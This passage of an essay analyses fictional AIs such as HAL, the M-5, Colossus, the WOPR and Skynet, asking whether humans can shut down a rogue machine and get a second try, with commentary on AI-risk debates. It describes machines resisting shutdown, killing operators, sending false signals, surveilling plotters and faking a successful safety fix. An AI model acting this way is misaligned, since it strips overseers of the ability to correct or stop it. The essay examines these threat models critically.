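Greater intelligence would have helped less with the other two weaknesses. A cleverer HAL could have copied itself only if another computer within reach could run the copy, and there may have been none on the ship. It could not have moved its own circuits, though it might have found a way to keep Bowman out of the room. In the film, once Bowman is inside, HAL tries to stop him only by talking.

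### The advisers, and Good's condition

I. J. Good, one of the film's scientific advisers, had already written about a machine far more capable than HAL. He was a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

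People who quote the passage often leave out this condition, according to James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, though it changes the meaning a good deal. Barrat takes it to show that Good did not expect people to know how to control the machine, so the machine would have to tell them. But the advice would be worth having only if the machine was already willing to be controlled, and people would need some other way to find that out.

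HAL is much less capable than Good's machine, but it still does not meet his condition. In the script, Bowman asks HAL whether anything is bothering it that might account for the false reports. HAL answers that the problem is in the antenna units and the test equipment, and that it is incapable of being wrong.

Good later became more pessimistic. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat quotes, he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

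It is unclear how much of this reached the film. The Guardian's 2009 obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, confirms that Kubrick consulted him and suggests that the 1965 paper made him an obvious choice. Sources disagree about where he advised Kubrick. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says he went to Hollywood in 1967, but David Banks's published interview with Good includes a photograph of him at the Borehamwood studios in England during production, which is better evidence. Clarke's novel does mention Good. In a passage reproduced in the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he and Marvin Minsky show in the 1980s how to grow artificial brains, which is the novel's explanation of how HAL can think.

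In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, recorded in 2011, Minsky, a pioneer of AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, remembers Kubrick asking about computer graphics and whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky replied that their voices would be very good, but he doubted they would understand much of what they said. He also influenced the computer's look, advising that a machine like HAL would consist of many black boxes, according to the Museum of the Moving Image's *Marvin Minsky and HAL 9000*.

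David Stork, who edited a book about HAL, goes further and believes that nobody except Kubrick and Clarke had more influence on the film's vision of computing. That may be right about the technology, but it can hardly be right about the murders. Minsky recalls in *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron* that Kubrick wouldn't tell him the plot, so he knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine. Good's interview with Banks doesn't suggest that Good shaped the plot either. The idea of a computer that kills to stay on most likely came from Kubrick and Clarke.

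### A victory staged as a death

The disconnection is slow and hard to watch. HAL admits to some poor decisions, promises that its work will return to normal, asks Bowman to stop and tells him that it is afraid. This is a talk-down scene with the roles reversed, in which the machine argues and the human refuses to listen. As Bowman removes the modules, HAL regresses to its earliest days. It recites the date and place where it became operational and offers to sing "Daisy Bell", a song its instructor taught it. Its voice gets deeper and slower until it stops. An IBM computer had sung the same song with a synthesised voice in 1961, according to The Register.

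*2001*, an online essay on the film, calls the disconnection scene heartbreaking and argues that human and computer effectively trade places. HAL pleads for its life while Bowman works almost without a word, much as HAL had silently watched the sleepers die. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asks whether a computer could have the guilty mind that the law requires for murder. If HAL has enough of a mind to be guilty, Bowman may also be killing someone when he disconnects it.

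Modemac sees something more hopeful in Bowman's attempt to rescue Poole. Boredom has made the two men almost machine-like, but as Bowman sets off in the pod his face comes alive and he makes his own plan. Modemac takes this as a sign that humanity can now exist without help from its tools. But Bowman depends on the pod to reach Poole, and he would have died on his return without its arms, its explosive bolts and the ship's airlock. Modemac also argues that HAL has become more human than the men it looks after, which makes its defeat an awkward triumph for humanity.

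The Register draws the opposite lesson, describing the film as a dark and disturbing portrait of murderous AI and of technology that leaves people with a sterile future. The film critic Bob Mondello, in Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023), remembers HAL as a shock in 1968, because earlier film robots had been strong rather than clever and had usually followed someone else's orders.

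The plot partly supports the idea of human mastery, since Bowman beats the computer with courage and quick thinking, but Kubrick's staging undercuts it. Four of the five crew are dead, and Bowman has destroyed the only other mind on the ship. The draft with the second HAL would have been more comforting, because that computer assures Bowman he is doing the right thing. In the finished film he hears only HAL's pleas and song, and then a recording made before the ship left Earth.

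## Colossus and WarGames: when pulling the plug is impossible or would start a war

Bowman could disconnect HAL because he could walk into the room that held its circuits. Other fictional machines defend their off switch, have no switch, or control weapons that will fire if anyone turns the machine off.

### Two machines that protect themselves

In Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954), a story of about 250 words, engineers link the computing machines of ninety-six billion inhabited planets into one, and Dwar Ev throws the switch that completes the circuit. His colleague asks the new machine whether there is a God, and it replies, "Yes, now there is a God." Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

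Brown's story is a very clear example of a first critical try. The separate machines had apparently done no harm, and the danger appears only once the engineers connect them. By the time anyone recognises the danger, the only attempt to stop the machine is already failing. Brown never explains how a calculating machine could control the weather, so the story illustrates what having no second try would be like but gives no reason to expect it.

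The heroes fare better in the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer", which aired in March 1968, a few weeks before *2001* opened. The starship Enterprise is testing the M-5, a computer that can run the ship with a crew of only twenty. The M-5 does very well in a mock battle, then changes course to destroy an unmanned freighter that posed no threat. The ship's doctor remarks that the M-5 is a fantastic machine with no off switch.

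Captain Kirk tries and fails to disengage the M-5 computer from the bridge. He goes to the engine room to shut it off at the source, but a force field knocks him back. When a crewman moves in to cut its power, the computer connects itself directly to the engines with a beam that vaporises him. Officers Spock and Scott then work on a relay between the computer and the steering. According to Memory Alpha, a *Star Trek* encyclopedia, the M-5 has already moved its controls to new lines and is sending false signals down the old ones. In the next exercise, it attacks four friendly ships with its weapons at full power and kills everyone aboard one of them, the Excalibur.

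Kirk can't disconnect the M-5, so he talks to it. Reactor's recap of the episode, *The Ultimate Computer*, describes the argument. The M-5 says it must survive in order to protect humanity. Kirk answers that it has committed murder. It says it can't have, so he tells it to scan the Excalibur, where it finds nobody alive. The M-5 believes murder is wrong and the penalty is death, so it shuts down and lowers the ship's shields, leaving itself open to attack. Spock and Scott can now disconnect it. Kirk still has to gamble that the other ships won't fire on a defenceless target, and they don't.

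Kirk's argument succeeds because of what the M-5 already believed. Its inventor, Richard Daystrom, had copied patterns from his own mind into the machine, including a horror of killing and some old-fashioned ideas about punishment. TrekToday's *The Ultimate Computer* points out that the Federation, which the Enterprise serves, no longer executes murderers. Kirk only had to tell the M-5 that the crew of the Excalibur was dead, and it condemned itself by its own morals. A computer with no objection to killing would have scanned the ship and kept firing.

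TrekToday also complains that the writers made Daystrom and the computer he built mad to avoid the harder question of what would happen if a machine did everything the M-5 was supposed to do.

An episode guide, also titled *The Ultimate Computer*, counts this as the fourth time Kirk has talked a computer to death. This kind of ending is older than *Star Trek*. In Isaac Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941), a robot that must never harm people breaks down when it finds that it will hurt them whether it lies, tells the truth or keeps quiet. The ending requires a machine that can neither break its rules nor set a contradiction aside. BOSS, a computer in the *Doctor Who* story "The Green Death" (1973), can set one aside. When the Doctor gives it a paradox, it pretends to struggle while it summons security.

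### Colossus: a computer that nobody can touch

The computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) has no conscience to appeal to, and people cannot reach a switch to turn it off. Joseph Sargent directed the film from a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones. Charles Forbin designed Colossus to control the nuclear weapons of the United States and its allies. It sits deep in the Rocky Mountains, with its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020), a blog that goes through the film scene by scene, quotes Forbin telling the press that Colossus is "self-sufficient, self-protected, self-generated" and that no human can touch it. The President adds that it has no emotions and cannot act unless there is a threat.

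Both men present this as the system's great strength. If somebody could switch off a nuclear deterrent, an enemy could too, so the designers have protected Colossus against everyone, including themselves. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, which reviews the computer as if it were a real product, finds most of the plot believable, but not that engineers would make the machine impossible to unplug. It argues that Colossus should have had a panic button. The objection is fair, though Soviet agents would have targeted the button. The review concedes that deciding who may pull the plug, and when, is not trivial.

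Colossus, like VIKI, is in one known place, and Forbin points out its location on television. Knowing the location doesn't help anyone who later wants to stop Colossus, because they can't get in.

Colossus shows warning signs before it does any harm. Soon after Forbin activates it, it announces that another system exists. This is Guardian, a Soviet computer with the same job, which the CIA had failed to identify. Colossus then asks for a link to Guardian, which nobody programmed it to do, in words that sound like an order. Forbin refuses and tells it not to repeat the request. When Colossus stays silent for half an hour, his staff conclude that they are still in charge, although the silence shows only that it will wait that long.

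The President soon approves the link anyway, hoping to learn what the Soviet machine can do. The two computers start with multiplication tables, move on to mathematics that nobody can follow and settle on a language that only they understand. Both governments now fear that the machines are trading secrets. People then make four attempts to regain control. TCM's *The Forbin Project* outlines the plot.

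| Attempt | Response | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments cut the link | Each computer launches a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link, but the American missile still destroys a Soviet oil field and a town | The computers control the missiles, and only they can stop one in flight |
| Forbin secretly meets Kuprin, Guardian's creator, to make a plan | The computers have Soviet agents kill Kuprin, and Colossus puts Forbin under constant watch | Colossus monitors communications all over the world, and a threat to Moscow makes the agents obey |
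| Programmers hide an overload in an ordinary test program | Colossus has two of them executed and names their replacements | Colossus learns of the plan, and the overload doesn't disable it |
| Technicians replace the missiles' triggers with fakes | Colossus lets them carry on, then detonates two missiles and kills thousands of people | It has been observing the work, and has had cameras put in the silos |

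The plotters do find one way to communicate privately. Forbin persuades Colossus that he needs several nights a week alone with a colleague, Cleo Markham, who pretends to be his mistress and carries his messages. The deception works, and the two begin a real affair. But their plan still requires someone to tamper with a missile that Colossus can see.

Forbin's side therefore gets the further attempts that Yudkowsky says humanity would not get, but they don't help. Retries help when people learn from each failure faster than their opponent does. Here, they lose an expert or a secret with each failure, and Colossus responds by watching them more closely. Suppose the first attempt has a 40 per cent chance of success and each failure halves the chance of the next. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is then 59 per cent, compared with 87 per cent if the odds stayed at 40 per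 cent. The chances in the film are lower than either figure, since it is hard to find a moment after activation when any plan had a real chance.

Colossus also has the patience that HAL lacked. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* contrasts the "neurotic" HAL with the emotionless, arrogant Colossus. The plotters expected their work on the missile triggers to take three years. When Colossus orders both countries to aim their missiles at the rest of the world, they see a chance to finish much sooner, and they celebrate. For a while they seem to be winning. Sci-fi Interfaces calls this the worst possible design, because users cannot see the system's real state. Developers who trust a clean test record could be in the same position.

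Colossus reveals what it knows in a worldwide broadcast to make an example of the plotters. It offers humanity either a peace of plenty or "the peace of unburied death". It says it has had to kill thousands to prevent the deaths of millions later.

Kirk's method would fail here because Colossus would readily agree that it has killed people, and it has a justification prepared. Sci-fi Interfaces estimates that wars have killed between 150 million and a billion people, so a machine that only counts lives would accept a million deaths to prevent another billion. The site replies that people stepped back from nuclear war in the real Cold War without a dictator forcing them to. It also faults Colossus for never explaining its forecasts before it starts killing. Both points are good, but neither would change what a machine does if its only goal is to prevent war. Its makers gave it that goal and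 left out many other things they wanted.

In the film's last scene, Colossus tells Forbin that in time he will regard it with love, and Forbin answers, "Never!" The novel ends on a more ambiguous "Never?" *Colossus*, an essay on the film, finds a "weary defeatism" in the ending and calls the premise too implausible for the warning to have much force. Stephen Saunders, in Fierce Network's *Where is your AI off switch now?*, instead praises the film for having no last-minute reversal. He argues that an AI wouldn't need missiles if turning it off had become too damaging.

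The film's plot is contrived, since it begins with a government irrevocably giving up control of its entire nuclear arsenal on the first day. But the heroes' defeats follow naturally from that decision. Most films about rogue AI instead have a plausible danger and a contrived escape.

### How *The Fall of Colossus* restores a human victory

Jones supplied an escape eight years after the first novel. In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), the computer has ruled for five years from a larger complex on the Isle of Wight. It has abolished war and poverty, but it also has a secret police, and people who plot against it are beheaded. A growing sect worships it as a god. Forbin works for it as Director of Staff and has accepted its rule. Cleo, now his wife, has joined a secret Fellowship that wants to destroy the computer.

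The Fellowship has no way to do so until Cleo receives a radio message from Mars. The senders offer to help, and ask for a circuit diagram of one of Colossus's input terminals and a sample of the data it receives. The sect arrests Cleo soon afterwards, and Colossus sends her to Tahiti for a brutal experiment on human emotion. Her arrest finally turns Forbin against the machine. He delivers the information and brings back a mathematical problem he can't understand. Edward Blake, the head of the Fellowship, feeds it into Colossus.

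It works, and Colossus begins to make mistakes in its speech while talking to Forbin. Colossus tries to warn him of a threat from space that it was preparing to meet, but breaks down before it can finish.

The destruction of Colossus causes trouble almost at once. Blake seizes power and uses automated warships to threaten the world's capitals. Two objects leave the orbit of Mars, and Forbin receives a radio message that its senders are coming and that he must not restart Colossus. The senders had helped people destroy Colossus, the only thing preparing to stop them. In the last book of the trilogy, *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), they turn out to want half of the Earth's oxygen, and taking it would kill nearly a quarter of humanity.

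This is only a limited human victory. People carry the weapon to its target, but somebody far more capable designed it, and the people carrying it didn't ask closely enough why. Forbin couldn't read the problem he was carrying, so he couldn't tell what else it might do. Carlsmith's AI guards present a similar difficulty, because people may be unable to check their work.

### WarGames: a shutdown that looks like an attack

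Colossus has to decide to retaliate. In *WarGames* (1983), the missiles would launch even after the computer in charge of them had stopped working.

*WarGames* starts with a drill in which some of the officers in American missile silos refuse to launch. The military responds by removing the officers and connecting the missiles to a computer, the WOPR, at the headquarters of NORAD, the command that watches for an attack on North America. *War Games* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, says that NORAD builds an AI because it can't trust humans to launch. A reader objects in the comments that the computer was supposed to launch only on human authority. The two descriptions are compatible, because the officials kept the decision for themselves and removed the people who might have refused to carry it out.

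David Lightman, a teenager looking for new computer games, gets into NORAD's WOPR computer by telephone and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. NORAD's screens show the simulated Soviet attack as a real one. Lightman disconnects, but the computer goes on playing. Just before the simulated missiles land, Lightman and the computer's designer, Stephen Falken, persuade the general in charge to wait before he retaliates. Bases that should have been destroyed then answer their phones, which shows that the attack is false. If it had been real, the general would have found out only after the bases were destroyed.

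The WOPR is still trying to finish the game, so it starts working out the launch code for itself. The general demands that somebody unplug it. An adviser explains that the computers in the silos would treat a shutdown as the destruction of NORAD, carry out their last instructions and launch.

If destroying the headquarters prevented retaliation, an enemy would have a strong reason to strike it first, so the silos treat silence from NORAD as proof of an attack. They would respond the same way if NORAD's own staff caused the silence, so this defense against a surprise attack also protects the computer from its operators, although nobody intended it to.

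The blogger would have unplugged the computers in the silos as well. A reader recalls that the film rules this out, because there are over a thousand missiles and no time. The same reader suggests a neater solution. The general could have lowered the alert level, because the system won't accept a launch code unless the forces are at DEFCON 1, the highest level. That would have been a safe way to stand down, and people are much more likely to find one if they look before the emergency.

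### What the computer learns

Lightman has the WOPR play tic-tac-toe against itself. There are only 255,168 possible games, few enough for a computer to play them all, and the result is always a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The machine plays faster and faster without finding a way to win. It then gets the launch code, but before launching, it runs through its plans for nuclear war in the same way and finds no winner in any of them. It calls war a strange game in which "the only winning move is not to play", and offers a game of chess instead.

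Strictly speaking, tic-tac-toe doesn't support that conclusion. A player loses nothing by drawing, so one who can't win might as well keep playing. In a nuclear war both sides lose almost everything, and each would have done better by staying out. The machine can learn from tic-tac-toe only that some games have no winning strategy, and it has to simulate nuclear wars to find out that nuclear war is one of them.

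The computer can do this because it can retry without limit. It simulates one war after another in a few minutes, loses them all and suffers no harm. The people watching would get only one real war, and few of them would survive to learn from it. Yudkowsky argues that engineers can't practise like this on a dangerous AI.

Two things had to go right for the WOPR to stop. Its simulations had to be accurate enough, because if it had underestimated the damage in even one plan, it might have found a victory there. Its goal also had to be one that the simulations could show to be unreachable. The WOPR never comes to care about the people it would kill. It stops because its goal is to win and it finds that it can't. If one plan had ended in a win, it would have known which war to start, and it already had the launch code.

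Another reader of the blog notes that the computer doesn't mean any harm. It doesn't understand what its actions imply. When Lightman asks whether the war is a game or real, it asks him what the difference is. The agents in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test made a similar but less dramatic mistake when they treated real people as part of an exercise.

The M-5 stops when somebody shows it a ship full of dead people, and the WOPR stops when somebody shows it a game it can't win, because these things matter by the machines' own standards. Forbin has nothing comparable to show Colossus, which has already taken the deaths into account and is winning. Whether someone can talk a machine down therefore depends more on the machine's goals than on the speaker's eloquence. If people could be sure that a machine had suitable goals, they would have less need to talk it down.

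### What Washington took from the film

*WarGames* had an unusually direct effect on policy, which Fred Kaplan describes in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. At a White House meeting a few days later, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the President thought.

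On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, a national policy on securing telecommunications and computer systems. It warned that these systems were highly vulnerable to interception and unauthorised access, and gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in protecting them. Some members of Congress disliked giving an intelligence agency so much influence over civilian computers. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for most civilian government systems instead.

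Reagan's question prompted the review, but the film was not the only cause of the directive. Specialists had known about the weakness for years. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation had written about it in 1967, and he later told the film's screenwriters that a boy like Lightman could plausibly get in, because officers who wanted to work from home sometimes left a line open.

The film also affected criminal law. Computational Complexity says that what Lightman did was not yet a federal crime, and that *WarGames* led to legislation making it one. Congress passed the first federal law against computer crime in October 1984, and a House committee's report on the bill cited the film as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into other systems. Senators had been proposing such laws since 1977, so the film probably hastened this one more than it inspired it. Hackers also named their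 DEF CON conference after the film's alert levels.

Officials thus learned to worry about intruders. This was reasonable, since a boy with a modem starts the crisis, using methods close to ones that already worked. But the directive and the 1984 law dealt with who could get into a computer, not how much authority it should have once it was running. Although better security would have kept Lightman out of the WOPR, the silos would still have been set to launch whenever NORAD fell silent, whether because of a Soviet missile or because a general had pulled the plug.

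## The Terminator and other stories that supply a second chance

In *WarGames*, an adviser warns the general just in time that unplugging the computer would start a nuclear war. Nobody warns the operators of Skynet, the military computer system in the *Terminator* films. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a machine from the future tells the story. The United States puts Skynet in charge of its strategic defence on 4 August 1997 and removes human decisions from it. Skynet learns faster and faster, and becomes self-aware in the early hours of 29 August. When the operators panic and try to pull the plug, Skynet fires its missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

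### A failed shutdown with survivors

The operators have 25 days to change their minds, but they act only when Skynet already has the missiles and a reason to use them. Skynet doesn't need to attack America directly, since it can count on Russia to retaliate.

In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, says that Skynet saw all people as a threat, not just the enemy, and decided "in a microsecond" to exterminate them. He doesn't mention an attempt to switch it off. In the later version, as Matthew Yglesias notes in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, people really are a threat to Skynet because they are trying to kill it. There it fights back for the same reason as HAL. In the first film it is closer to VIKI, which decides for itself that humans are the problem.

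For Reese all this is history, so the shutdown has failed before the first film begins. If Skynet had a decisive strategic advantage, the story would end there. But Skynet keeps some of the survivors alive as slave labour, and John Connor teaches them to fight. By 2029 his resistance has broken Skynet's defences. Humanity gets its second try because Skynet, which could destroy civilisation in a day, fails to kill the remaining people over the next three decades.

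When Skynet is about to lose, it sends a Terminator, a robot that looks human, back to 1984 to kill John Connor's mother, Sarah, before he is born. The resistance sends Reese after it. Both sides try again in *Terminator 2*, set in 1995. Skynet sends a more advanced model to kill John as a boy, and the resistance sends a captured Terminator that it has reprogrammed to protect him.

Sarah therefore has nearly what Yudkowsky wished for when he imagined people going back in time after each disaster. She knows when the war will start, which company will make it possible and which engineer will do the work. But Skynet can also use time travel to try again. Sarah and John have to survive every attack, and even with an 80 per cent chance of surviving each one, they would have only about a 50 per cent chance of surviving three. It helps them that Skynet sends its assassins more or less one at a time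 in the films.

### How the sequels undo each victory

Sarah ends the first film by crushing the Terminator in a hydraulic press. In *Terminator 2*, a company called Cyberdyne has recovered the machine's chip and one of its arms and is basing a new kind of processor on them. Skynet's failed attempt to kill Sarah has therefore made its own invention possible. SF Encyclopedia's entry on *Terminator 2* calls this a causal loop, in which technology sent into the past leads to its own creation.

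In the second film, the heroes tell the engineer Miles Dyson what his research will lead to, and he dies helping them destroy it. They melt down the chip and arm left over from the first Terminator. The friendly Terminator then asks Sarah to lower it into the molten steel too, because somebody could learn from its chip and it cannot destroy itself. Unlike the rogue machines in films, which resist being switched off, this one has a goal that requires its own destruction.

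James Cameron, who directed both films, meant this victory to last. He and his co-writer, William Wisher, left no opening for a sequel, and Cameron shot but later dropped an ending that showed an elderly Sarah in a peaceful future. In an interview for Syd Field's *James Cameron Terminator 2*, he compared history to a rope stretched between two points and wondered whether someone could pull it slightly out of the way, cut it and send it in another direction. The rights later changed hands, and other film-makers undid the victory in sequels.

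| Film | What the heroes achieve | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Sarah destroys the Terminator | Cyberdyne builds on its remains |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | They destroy the remains and the research | In *Terminator 3* (2003), the military has developed Skynet anyway |
| *Terminator Salvation* (2009) | The resistance destroys Skynet's base in San Francisco | Most of Skynet's network survives |
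| *Terminator Genisys* (2015) | They stop Skynet from going online disguised as an operating system | Its core survives in an underground shelter |
| *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) | They destroy an assassin from the future | Skynet is gone, but another military AI, Legion, will start a war of its own |

The films move the date of the war from 1997 to 2003, then to 2017, and then to the early 2020s, while a television series sets it in 2011. The reasons are partly commercial. The makers of *Salvation*, *Genisys* and *Dark Fate* each planned a trilogy, so the enemy had to outlast the first film. *Dark Fate* ignores the three films before it and keeps the 1991 film's victory over Skynet, but its writers invented a new enemy, Legion, a cyberwarfare system with no connection to Cyberdyne.

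The new villain makes *Dark Fate* a better story about technology than its box-office losses suggest. If several groups are working towards the same invention, sabotaging one of them delays the invention but doesn't prevent it. Yglesias likes *Terminator 3* for the same reason. He thinks Sarah is naive to believe that blowing up a research programme will prevent the war, because the American military is large and well funded and fears falling behind its rivals.

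The characters tend to blame destiny instead. The Terminator in the third film tells John that "Judgment Day is inevitable", and by the end John believes it. The SF Encyclopedia entry on *Terminator 3* finds an even bleaker message in the film, which is to find your significant other and hide. People can't do anything about destiny, but they can sometimes slow an arms race or agree on rules for it. If they can't, they can use the delay to make the machine safer.

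Nobody in the films uses the delay this way. Destroying Cyberdyne gains John about six years. He spends them living off the grid and hoping the war won't come, while the air force builds Skynet with Cyberdyne's patents.

### The missing core in *Terminator 3*

In *Terminator 3*, a computer virus is spreading through servers all over the world. Robert Brewster, the general in charge of Skynet, hesitates to give it control, but he switches it on under pressure from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officers believe Skynet is their strongest tool for removing the virus. The virus is Skynet itself, which has created the emergency to get the authority it needs.

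Before he dies, Brewster directs his daughter Kate and John to Crystal Peak, a bunker in the Sierra Nevada. John assumes that Skynet's core is there and that they can destroy it before the missiles launch. Inside, they find a decades-old fallout shelter built for important officials. Brewster sent them there to keep them alive. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the equipment is too basic to engage Skynet. According to the *Terminator 3* page on Terminator Wiki, a fan site, there is no core, because Skynet is software running on thousands of computers. The missiles launch, and John answers frightened people on the radio.

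The scene is a good correction to *2001*, in which HAL's mind occupies one room. It also makes the heroes' delay of the war look counterproductive, because Skynet became harder to switch off in the meantime. In the earlier timeline it had a central core that people could in principle attack, but by 2003 computing has changed and the core is gone.

Skynet has no core, so people can't stop it with a single strike, but it still needs computers and electricity. If it runs on ordinary computers, a nuclear war will destroy many of them, along with the power stations and cables that the rest depend on. Skynet should therefore be one of the main casualties of its own attack. The film never explains how it survives the next few months, and a system intelligent enough to trick the air force would surely have waited until it had safer hardware.

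*Terminator 3* also has a successful shutdown, on a much smaller scale. The enemy assassin reprograms the friendly Terminator to kill John. John urges it to choose between its old orders and its new ones, and it forces itself to shut down before it can hurt him. John survives because he persuades the machine to stop, which works for the same reason as Kirk's argument with the M-5.

### Are the films a good guide to AI risk?

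Yglesias published his defence of the *Terminator* comparison in 2022. He argues that the danger in these films lies in what happens mostly offscreen, where people instruct a powerful system to deal with threats and it turns on them. Arnold Schwarzenegger firing a shotgun has almost nothing to do with it. He thinks the plug-pulling story rightly teaches people to worry about the design of a dangerous system before building it, because trying to disable it afterwards could end in disaster. He also thinks a law against AI research wouldn't solve the problem, since it would give China the lead and somebody would still have to work out how to build a safe system.

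He also argues that most people will never read a book like Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he admits to skimming, but a great many have seen the films. Even so, he isn't sure how much public awareness matters.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has found the comparison with *The Terminator* less helpful. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every article about the institute's early work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". She says people asked to imagine a powerful AI think of a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems have no malevolence or human intent.

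The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* sets out the objection in more detail. It criticises news stories illustrated with an armed, evil-looking robot for wrongly suggesting that the machine must be conscious, evil and a robot. A driverless car can run someone over whether or not it feels anything. People will flood an anthill to build a dam even though they don't hate ants. A very capable AI with an internet connection could do great harm without a body, for example by paying or manipulating people to act for it.

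The films make two of these mistakes. Robots fill most of the running time, and Skynet's self-awareness is the turning point, though the plot would work just as well if it only became more capable. The films mostly don't portray the AI as evil, although critics accuse them of this more than anything else. The journalist Kelsey Piper, discussing the films with Yglesias on a podcast, dismissed the idea of robots developing "a deep loathing for humanity". A writer who posts as skluug on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people interested in AI safety write, defended the films. Skluug points out that Skynet attacks because people are a danger to it, and that Schwarzenegger plays the Terminator as a killer with no emotions. Critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine compares humanity to a plague.

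skluug also looks at a Vox article with a headline saying that an AI disaster won't look like *The Terminator*. The article relies on two scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in one of which AI systems seek influence. Vox took this to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had included control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". At least one well-known alternative to the films is therefore closer to them than it first appeared.

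skluug's other argument is about honesty. People who say that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describe machines killing everyone, will confuse their listeners or seem to be hiding something. In the later *followup on terminator*, skluug withdrew the charge of dishonesty after readers objected that busy people decide quickly whether an idea deserves their attention, and that engineers and policy staff are likely to be put off by science fiction. Another reader had found the opposite when explaining AI risk. His listeners easily separated the time travel from the serious part, and the comparison made the danger feel more real to them. A third suggested testing the question properly, which is more than most people on either side had done.

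The most damaging criticism in that exchange came from a reader who complained that the films are almost entirely about people winning physical fights against machines, which would never happen if an AI's abilities jumped suddenly. The reader counted three hours of film undermining the message for every ten minutes conveying it. Another wrote that there would be no robot war because people would lose instantly. skluug concedes part of this, agreeing that the war with Skynet is a roughly fair fight in which the machines never do anything very clever, probably because there would be no film otherwise. A real danger might then be "worse than Terminator".

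On the question of second tries, this criticism is right and Yglesias's defence is incomplete. The dialogue in *Terminator 2* about the failed attempt to pull the plug is one of the best short accounts in popular film of why people might get only one attempt. But the films spend nearly all their time on further attempts, and a viewer who remembers the molten steel instead of that dialogue will learn nearly the opposite lesson.

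A short story by Stuart Armstrong, quoted in skluug's follow-up, imagines how a more capable machine would behave. Skynet sends a Terminator to destroy a program on a laptop in a university computing department. The Terminator shoots up the building and aims at the laptop. The program has no weapons and can win only by talking, so it displays a message asking the Terminator to wait and offering to help its master.

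Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* rejects the whole subject, arguing that takeover stories reflect a misunderstanding of AI and distract from more mundane and more likely risks. Film fans and the Future of Life Institute would disagree, but a film can't settle how likely the danger is. AISafety.info, a site that introduces newcomers to the field, sensibly recommends using such stories as illustrations rather than arguments.

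### *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*: the 117th attempt

Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026) makes retries part of the plot. A man walks into a diner in Los Angeles and says he comes from a future in which a superintelligent AI has destroyed humanity. He believes some combination of the people there can prevent this, but he doesn't know which, and he has already tried 116 times.

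Trial and error would be hopeless if he learned nothing from each attempt. He takes seven people with him this time. If the diner had forty customers, there would be more than 18 million ways to choose seven of them, and 117 attempts would cover almost none of these. He has to remember who was useful and what went wrong. He knows, for instance, that an enemy will turn up at a certain house, but past enemies have ranged from mercenaries to a million rats, so he can't be sure what kind to expect.

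Unusually for the genre, he plans to install safety protocols in the AI before it becomes sentient, rather than prevent or unplug it, because he thinks somebody will create it in every possible timeline. A nine-year-old boy nearby is writing the code, and he has one evening and a group of strangers to help him reach it. AI safety researchers would not expect to succeed under those conditions, but his plan is much closer to what they hope to do than anything Sarah Connor tries.

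Most of the group die or fall behind on the way. Ingrid, a children's party entertainer who is allergic to electronics, reaches the machine. The boy offers her a virtual world and tells her that the man from the future is her son. She refuses and inserts the protocol. It seems to work, and the survivors celebrate.

Then the man senses that something is wrong. He sets off the device strapped to his body, which he had said was a bomb but is really his time machine, and vanishes. Ingrid realizes that the AI has tricked them and tries to warn the others as an ambulance takes her away. In the last scene, back at the diner, the man tells a bewildered Ingrid that he now plans to use rats to infect the whole world with her allergy, and he begins his speech for the 118th time.

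The ending therefore presents the latest attempt as a failure that looked like a success. The simple arithmetic of retries leaves out that a person has to know an attempt has failed before trying again. The AI can't take away the man's time machine, but it can make him believe he no longer needs it. If he had stayed to celebrate for another hour, the 117th attempt might have been the last, with nobody aware that it had failed. Colossus gets much the same effect by letting the plotters work on its missiles.

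The new plan also stops targeting the AI directly. The allergy would make people unable to live with the technology they depend on, so there would be less for a machine to take over. It might also do great harm, since so many hospitals use electronics. The film ends before anyone learns how the plan turns out, and the man can always come back if it goes badly.

### *Horizon Zero Dawn*: a shutdown after everyone is dead

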